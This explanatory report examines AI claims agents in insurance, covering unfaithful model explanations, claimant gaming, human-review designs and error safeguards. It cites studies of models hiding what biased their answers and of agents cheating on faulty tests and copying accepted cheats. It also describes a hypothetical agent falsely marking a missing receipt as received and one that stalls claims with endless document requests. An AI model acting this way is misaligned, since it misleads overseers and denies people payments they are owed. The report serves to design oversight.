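*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested two models on multiple-choice questions that came with worked examples. In one test, the correct answer to every example was "(A)," which pushed the models toward choosing (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36 percent. The researchers examined 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

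Models that reason at length before answering did better but were still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

The problem looks much smaller when nobody plants a bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which models answered pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and invented a justification each time. This happened in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

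Developers have since replaced all these models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a claims agent would behave in late 2026. The studies with planted hints are probably the closer comparison, because claimants also plant hints. In the persuasion experiments, the customer's false statement about a receipt is a kind of hint. An agent influenced by a frightening story or a confident tone could pay or refuse a claim and then cite only the policy.

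People also give explanations that leave out what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A human adjuster's letter may likewise leave out what influenced the decision. But an insurer can run an agent on the same file again with one thing changed, which it can't do with an adjuster who remembers the case.

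Suppose the insurer runs the kitchen claim through the agent 20 times as submitted, and the agent recommends refusal in 19. When the insurer changes the wording of the plumber's note to "burst", the agent recommends refusal in 2. This is good evidence that the note's wording affected the recommendation. If changing the owner's neighborhood also cut refusals from 19 to 8, the letter about the slow leak would omit an important and possibly illegal reason for the refusal.

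Changing one fact at a time can miss a reason if two reasons are each enough for refusal. If the policy has lapsed and the claim is for a slow leak, the agent will still recommend refusal when either fact is changed, so neither appears to matter. The insurer would have to change both together and then each separately. It could avoid some of this work by having ordinary software apply the policy to the agent's recorded findings. The record would then show accurately how "slow leak" led to a refusal, but not why the model reached that finding.

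In an ordinary denial letter, the contractual reason matters more than how the model reached its decision. The policyholder needs to know which facts and policy terms she can dispute, and a person can check both against the file. An account of how the model reached its decision is more useful to a regulator looking for discrimination across thousands of claims. It also matters under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because a plausible explanation written afterward doesn't establish which procedure the insurer actually applied.

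### How a precise reason teaches claimants what to say

If the insurer's letter gives the plumber's phrase "dripped for months" as the reason for refusing the claim, a dishonest owner knows which words to change. So do the people she tells and any company that has collected a thousand such letters.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) gave the standard mathematical account of this problem in *Strategic Classification*. A decision-maker announces a rule, and each person can then change what the rule sees, at a cost. In insurance terms, someone whose true features are x will present features y if the rule pays for y and

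L > c(x, y)

where L is the value of the claim and c is the cost of the change. The decision-maker should therefore choose a rule that works on the features people will present after they have adapted. The researchers found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs, but showed that the problem is computationally intractable for arbitrary ones.

Suppose an agent pays a $7,000 claim if its evidence scores at least 60 out of 100, and faking each extra point costs $500. A claimant would fake up to 14 points, so the insurer could raise the threshold to 74 to keep out claims that really score below 60. An honest owner whose evidence scores 65 would then have to spend $4,500 on better evidence to collect $7,000. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that making a rule more robust to gaming generally increases this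 burden on honest people.

If faking a point costs only $1, no threshold works, because a claimant could afford to fake 7,000 points. Wording is roughly this cheap to fake. A chatbot can change "dripped" to "burst" for free, so an agent that gives weight to the owner's choice of words will become less accurate as soon as claimants learn that it does.

*Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) models a decision-maker who tells each rejected person about a change that would have led to approval. The person makes the change if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. The decision-maker can choose which changes to reveal. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but a simple method that adds the most useful explanation at each step is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible benefit from the explanations.

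Their result is encouraging for lending, because a borrower who pays off a credit card after a rejection may really become more likely to repay a loan. It applies poorly to the kitchen claim, because nothing the owner does now can change whether the hose burst last month. An explanation can only lead her to supply better evidence of what happened or to fabricate it. In health insurance, an explanation can work more like it does in lending, because a patient told to try a cheaper drug first can do so.

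### Why secrecy is a weak answer

Vague denial letters would make gaming harder, but often not hard enough to deter it. Suppose a claim could have failed for any of five reasons, and faking evidence on each costs $100. Without a precise reason, a dishonest policyholder would have to spend $500 instead of $100. That might stop someone claiming $300 for spoiled food, but not someone claiming $7,000 for a kitchen. An honest policyholder would also waste time answering four objections that the insurer never had.

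People also learn about secret rules from each other. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who must guess a hidden rule from earlier decisions. It finds that secrecy can worsen the decision-maker's own results, because people adapt to a mistaken version of the rule and those who deserve approval can be rejected. Secrecy also favors companies that file thousands of appeals over a homeowner with one claim.

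A better defense is to base decisions on facts that somebody else can confirm, and to be specific about them. The table applies this to several reasons an insurer might give for refusing the kitchen claim.

| Reason in the letter | If the hose really burst | If it had dripped for months |
|---|---|---|
| The owner didn't describe the leak as sudden | She can reword her account | She can reword it the same way |
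| The plumber's note has no date | She can ask him for a dated copy | She has to alter the note and hope nobody calls him |
| An engineer found long-term wear on the hose | She can ask for a second examination | She has to substitute another hose |
| A smart water meter recorded a small, steady flow for weeks | She can show that it came from something else | She has to explain away the water company's data |

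The first reason barely helps tell the two owners apart, but the others are harder for a dishonest owner to answer than for an honest one. They still have limits, since a plumber can lie, a slow drip can be too small for a meter to register, and most homes don't have such a meter.

Whether specific denial letters do more good than harm depends on how well the insurer checks the evidence claimants send in reply. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them valid, and a specific letter leads to the correction of 80 more valid claims than a vague one would. Suppose also that 30 percent of the 800 claimants with invalid claims respond to the specific letter with false evidence. If half of that evidence succeeds, the insurer pays 120 claims it shouldn't. If the insurer verifies the evidence, for example by calling a plumber named in it, and only 5 percent succeeds, it pays 12.

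The law lets insurers keep some fraud detection methods secret. California doesn't require a denial letter to reveal anything that could alert a claimant to a fraud investigation, and British data protection law lets an insurer withhold data if disclosing it would hinder the detection of crime. An insurer could therefore keep its list of warning signs private but still tell the owner that the plumber denies having written the note. It shouldn't be able to refuse a claim just because the fraud score was high, since a score isn't a fact about the hose that she can respond to.

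Some people will embellish a valid claim to satisfy the agent. In *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), a ship's engine room had flooded, and the owner's manager falsely told the insurers that the crew had heard an alarm and ignored it because of rough weather. The UK Supreme Court held that the lie didn't defeat the claim, because the policy covered the loss whether or not the story was true. Similarly, if a burst hose damaged a homeowner's kitchen, she could still be paid in Britain after falsely saying she had heard a bang, but claiming for damage that never happened would still be fraud.

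Relying on verifiable facts is hardest on honest people who didn't know what evidence to keep. If the kitchen owner threw away the hose before anyone examined it, even a very clear denial letter comes too late to help her. When she first reports the leak, the insurer could tell her to keep the hose, photograph the break and ask the plumber to write down what he found. A dishonest claimant would receive the same instructions, but would still have to produce a burst hose.

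## Which decisions should go to a person: designing escalation

If the kitchen owner answers a denial letter with new evidence, someone who can change the decision has to read that evidence. Few insurers can afford to have people examine every claim carefully, so an insurer with a claims agent has to choose which decisions people see. It could have a person sign every decision. It could let the agent pay claims but leave refusals to people, or let the agent decide every claim except those it is unsure about. Or it could let the agent decide every claim while people check a random sample.

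### Four designs on the same workload

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a week, and its agent proposes to refuse 1,200 and pay 8,800. It is wrong on 240 of the refusals and 264 of the payments. A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each claim and catches half the mistakes in the claims they review. If the agent sends reviewers the 1,000 claims on which its confidence is lowest, those claims will include half of its mistakes. A random check covers 2 percent of all claims.

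| Design | Review hours per week | Wrong refusals caught, of 240 | Wrong payments caught, of 264 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person signs everything | 2,500 | 120 | 132 |
| The agent pays, only people refuse | 300 | 120 | 0 |
| The agent decides, people get uncertain cases | 250 | 60 | 66 |
| The agent decides, people check 2% at random | 50 | about 2 | about 3 |

The error rates are invented, but the differences between the designs would be similar at other rates.

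Having a person sign every decision catches the most mistakes only because the table is based on 15 minutes of review per claim. That would take about 71 people, each reviewing for 35 hours a week. Ten people would have about two minutes per claim. The insurer can exploit this design by keeping the signature but cutting the review time, as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews suggest. Claimants can exploit it with any forgery that passes a quick review.

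If the agent can pay claims but only a person can refuse them, people can catch wrong refusals, but nobody sees the claims the agent wrongly pays. Claimants can therefore profit from learning which claims it will pay. The insurer can also exploit this rule by having the agent underpay or delay claims, which may not count as refusing them.

Sending uncertain cases to a person catches both kinds of mistake at low cost but misses those the agent makes confidently. An agent that consistently misreads a rule, as some models in InsClaimBench did, may well report high confidence each time. A claimant can avoid review by submitting a tidy forged file, while an honest claimant with missing receipts waits for a person. The insurer can also quietly lower the confidence the agent needs to decide alone.

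A random check corrects hardly any individual claims, so in the short run much of what either side does wrong will go uncorrected. But claimants can't influence which claims are checked, and over a year the check would cover more than 10,000 claims, enough to reveal the agent's repeated mistakes. It works better alongside another design than as the only protection.

### How many reviewers it takes

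Leaving the 1,200 refusals to people takes 300 hours a week. Randomly checking 2 percent of the 8,800 payments adds 44 hours, for a total of 344, which is enough work for about ten full-time reviewers. The table shows how that total changes.

| Share of claims the agent proposes to refuse | 5 minutes each | 15 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 hours | 173 hours | 345 hours |
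| 12% | 115 hours | 344 hours | 688 hours |
| 20% | 180 hours | 540 hours | 1,080 hours |

Real refusal rates cover much of this range. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 7.7 percent of prior authorization requests in 2024, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). Becker's *Claims denial rates up, prior auth denials down in 2024* reports an initial denial rate of 11.81 percent that year on claims from American hospitals and doctors. In Massachusetts, commercial health insurers denied about one claim in five.

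If the refusal rate rose from 12 to 20 percent and the insurer hired no more reviewers, the time per review would fall from 15 minutes to less than 10. An agent that becomes too strict therefore gives reviewers less time to catch its mistakes.

The 44 hours spent checking payments are mainly useful for estimating how many payments are wrong. If the true rate is 3 percent, one week's 176 checks would estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points, and three months of checks to within 0.7. But reviewers who miss half the wrong payments would report a rate of 1.5 percent. The sampled claims need a more thorough investigation than usual, such as a call to the plumber, so 15 minutes per claim may not be enough.

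### How "pay but never refuse" breaks down

Once customers know about a limit like Nemo's AUD 500, they have a reason to claim slightly less. Allianz says 95 percent of requests are for AUD 500 or less, and many of those could be just under the limit.

Bunching just under the limit for automatic payment isn't always fraud. A customer who lost AUD 530 of food might claim AUD 499 to get paid sooner, which saves the insurer money. To check for fraud, the insurer could compare the number of claims at each amount before and after it introduced automatic payment. If there are 200 more claims just under the limit and 200 fewer just above it, customers are probably trimming their claims. If the drop is instead in claims for around AUD 200, customers are probably adding food they never had.

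Claimants can also split a loss. The kitchen owner could claim separately for the floor, each cabinet and the rug, keeping every claim below the limit. The insurer can cap what the agent may pay to one customer, address or bank account over, say, 12 months, and send anything above that to a person. A family hit by three storms would wait longer for its third payment but could still get it.

Random checks at a rate of 2 percent won't deter much fraud. In the earlier checking model for forged photographs, if a check detects 80 percent of false claims, the penalty would have to be almost AUD 31,000 to deter a false AUD 500 claim. Most of the deterrence has to come from cheap automatic checks on every claim, such as Nemo's comparison with weather records.

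An agent that can't refuse a claim can still keep asking for documents. It could ask the kitchen owner for a dated note from the plumber, then the hose, then three years of water bills. If 15 percent of the remaining claimants give up at each request, 48 percent will have given up after four requests, without a single refusal. Guidewire's sample agent can ask for more information without approval when the estimated exposure is below the threshold, and its code doesn't limit the number of requests.

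Insurers already commonly deny claims because of missing paperwork. Administrative reasons, such as incomplete forms and coding errors, accounted for 80 percent of denied medical and surgical claims from health professionals in Massachusetts, according to *1 in 5 Massachusetts commercial health insurance claims denied in 2024* from Becker's.

The insurer could set a deadline, such as 14 days after the first request, by which a person must either pay the claim or refuse it with reasons. If 5 percent of the 10,000 claims reached the deadline, these decisions would take up to 125 more hours a week. The insurer should also count a claim as refused if the policyholder abandons it after a request, because otherwise an obstructive agent will have a misleadingly low refusal rate.

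Guidewire's checklist includes two questions for the insurer to answer: what the agent does if no approval arrives in time, and who takes over if the approver is away. Paying claims automatically when the deadline passes would give the insurer a strong reason to staff the approval queue, but it would also give dishonest claimants a reason to flood it. The rule would therefore suit small claims, such as spoiled food, better than large ones, such as a $7,000 kitchen.

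### When an agent should ask for help

A common engineering rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that an agent should escalate if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is over its spending limit. Spending limits are easy to program, and an insurer can treat refusals as irreversible because most people never appeal. Choosing the right confidence threshold is harder.

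DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent with accurate confidence should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If a review costs $15, the agent should be at least 94 percent sure before deciding a $250 claim alone, and 99.8 percent sure for a $7,000 claim.

The result depends on whose losses the insurer counts. Suppose it ignores what a wrong refusal costs the kitchen owner and counts only a 12 percent chance of handling a $200 appeal. A wrong refusal then costs the insurer $24 on average, and the threshold falls to 37.5 percent. The agent would never escalate a refusal, because an agent choosing between paying and refusing should be at least 50 percent sure of the answer it picks.

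The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies junior AI agents that can pass work to a senior one, allows for the senior agent making mistakes. When the junior agent has finished its work, the threshold is the senior's chance of being right minus the same cost ratio. Zhang and colleagues found that claims experts working without AI made the right payment decision 96.8 percent of the time, which gives a threshold of 96.6 percent for the $7,000 claim. If hurried reviewers were right 85 percent of the time, the threshold would fall to 84.8 percent. An insurer could therefore use its poor reviews to justify reviewing fewer claims.

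DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models made this choice when predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals and other human decisions. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then had it choose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. An insurer could therefore sharply change how many claims reach people by switching models.

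Without this information, most of the models were overconfident. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80 percent when it was 78. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 on one group of online comments. An insurer should therefore test an agent's confidence separately for each type of claim, such as burst pipes, thefts and vet bills.

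Training a small Qwen model to calculate the expected cost of an error made its escalation decisions almost perfect, even on a task it hadn't trained on. But the researchers were telling it how accurate its predictions were, and its score fell to about 84 percent when they stopped. A claims agent doesn't automatically have this accuracy figure, so the insurer would have to estimate it from similar past claims that people had carefully checked. Lieberthal and colleagues say research is still needed on when confidence scores or a claim's complexity should trigger human review.

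Experiments on fact-checking support automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, and trusted their own judgment too much to follow the prediction as often as they should have. When the AI was uncertain, showing people its prediction added almost nothing. In an August 2026 update, the researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the older GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI would barely beat full automation.

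That last result probably doesn't carry over to claims yet. GPT-5.6 Sol's payment decisions in InsClaimBench were about 17 percentage points less accurate than the experts'. Also, the statements in the fact-checking experiment came from a database, whereas a claimant can write a file to make the agent confident.

### Reviewers who decide before seeing the answer

Zhang and colleagues' experts decided each case themselves, but a reviewer at an insurer usually starts from the agent's recommendation. How much that recommendation distorts the reviewer's judgment seems to vary widely. The mammography study described earlier found very large effects, though *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the study used a simulated AI system and that its figures don't translate directly to practice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation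 bias in only about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

An insurer could have reviewers record their own decision before showing them the agent's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order with 70 doctors and written medical cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent if they assessed the case before seeing the AI's assessment, and 85 percent if they saw the AI's first. The last two scores weren't significantly different, although doctors who saw the AI's assessment first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

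This is weak evidence against having reviewers judge first. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following its advice usually helped them. An insurer worried about wrong refusals needs to know what happens when the agent is wrong, and the trial's overall scores don't show those cases separately.

Judging first took doctors 57 to 92 seconds longer per case, depending on whether the analysis included those who hadn't followed instructions. The same proportional increase would add roughly 27 to 44 hours a week to reviewing 1,200 refusals. An insurer could reduce the added time by using the method on a random tenth of the refusals.

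The insurer should also save the agent's recommendation before the agent can see the reviewer's. In a sample of cases from the trial, the AI's assessment included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. An agent influenced in this way would seem to confirm the reviewer's decision without providing an independent opinion.

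### Agents that check other agents

A second agent would be a much cheaper reviewer than a person. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that an AI reviewer can be very good at rejecting bad work and still fail to stop other agents from copying that work.

Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. When agents could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

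In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat too. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterward.

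Suppose a claims agent can't close a file without a receipt, so it marks a missing receipt as received. If other agents can read that file as an example of a settled claim, they might do the same. If a person discovers the problem three weeks later, correcting the original file may not stop the other agents from marking missing receipts as received.

Vaid's percentages shouldn't be applied to claims, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The risk of copying is probably small in a system like Nemo, where each agent does a different job on one claim, and greater where many copies of an agent share notes or past decisions.

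Cheating can also start without a researcher planting it. Google DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 open problems, and one agent discovered an exploit that spread through their shared library, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Some agents challenged the cheating. The agents had a tool for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it. Letting a claims agent escalate problems is of little use unless somebody reads what it sends.

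Starting a fresh agent for each claim is an easy precaution. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Keeping rejected decisions out of the shared record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

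### Safeguards against the insurer's own incentive

According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management*, federal regulations require nearly all state unemployment insurance agencies to investigate random samples of their own decisions, including refusals, to find errors, and the results are public.

The Benefit Accuracy Measurement program has covered denials since 2001. For 2024, it sampled 23,676 payments and 23,992 denials, based on figures in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Investigators use the existing file but also try to gather new evidence from workers and employers.

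*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), an advocacy group's brief based on the federal data, reports that between 9 and 19 percent of denials were improper over the past ten years. The samples also show where errors are common. In 2023, about 35 percent of Georgia's denials for insufficient past wages or hours were improper, compared with 11 percent nationally, and incorrect wage records accounted for nearly all the errors in those Georgia denials. Georgia's figure comes from only 146 cases and could easily be off by 8 percentage points, but the gap is too large to be chance.

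California made some error in 97 percent of its denials of this type, although only about 26 percent were improper. Most of the rest were correct decisions made through a faulty procedure. Appeals would reveal little about these procedural errors, because correcting them wouldn't get the worker any money.

Appeal results can also make a system look much worse than it is. LeadingAge reports that in Medicare's review program for home health services, the contractor's accuracy rate was 97.7 percent in fiscal 2024, but 51.6 percent of first-level appeals succeeded. The program approved 84.4 percent of requests, so if the accuracy rate covers all requests, at most about 15 percent of the refusals could have been wrong. Appeals to outside reviewers reveal even less about typical denials. In Affordable Care Act plans, people filed external appeals in only 4 percent of the cases where insurers had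 upheld a denial, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

A private insurer could improve on the unemployment program by hiding the original decision from the second reviewer. Re-reviewing 2 percent of the 1,200 weekly refusals would mean 24 cases a week, or 12 hours of work at 30 minutes each. The insurer would have to report the share of wrong refusals alongside the share of wrong payments, so managers couldn't improve one number by ignoring the other.

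The results matter only if somebody has to act on them. The insurer could commit in advance to suspending the agent's part in refusals whenever reviewers find 11 or more wrong ones among 100. This rule would trigger a suspension in about 1 month in 100 if 5 percent of refusals were really wrong, and in about 9 months in 10 if 15 percent were. The power to stop the system should belong to someone whose pay and budget don't depend on claims savings.

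How reviewers are paid matters for the same reason. CTI, which audited claims for Nevada's public employees' health plan, says it received only the agreed audit fees. Medicare's WISeR pilot instead pays reviewers from the spending they prevent. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for finding more claims to refuse, but it doesn't make an auditor fully independent, since the auditor may want another contract.

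| Safeguard | Status | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay doesn't depend on savings | In use at CTI | The auditor may want to please the client |
| Re-review of a random sample of denials | In use for unemployment insurance | State agencies investigate their own decisions |
| The second reviewer can't see the first decision | Only proposed for denials; doctors tested judging before seeing AI advice | The medical trial didn't isolate wrong advice |
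| Equal measurement of wrong payments and wrong refusals | In use for unemployment insurance | Investigators often can't interview the worker |
| A fixed error rate that stops the system | Only proposed | The insurer could weaken the rule |
| Outside access to logs | In use where regulators can inspect claim files or AI tools; only proposed for independent researchers | Logs contain private data and can help fraudsters |

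In this example, human review of refusals, a random check of payments, deadlines and blind re-review would together take about 480 hours a week. That is less than a fifth of the time that a 15-minute review of every claim by a person would require.
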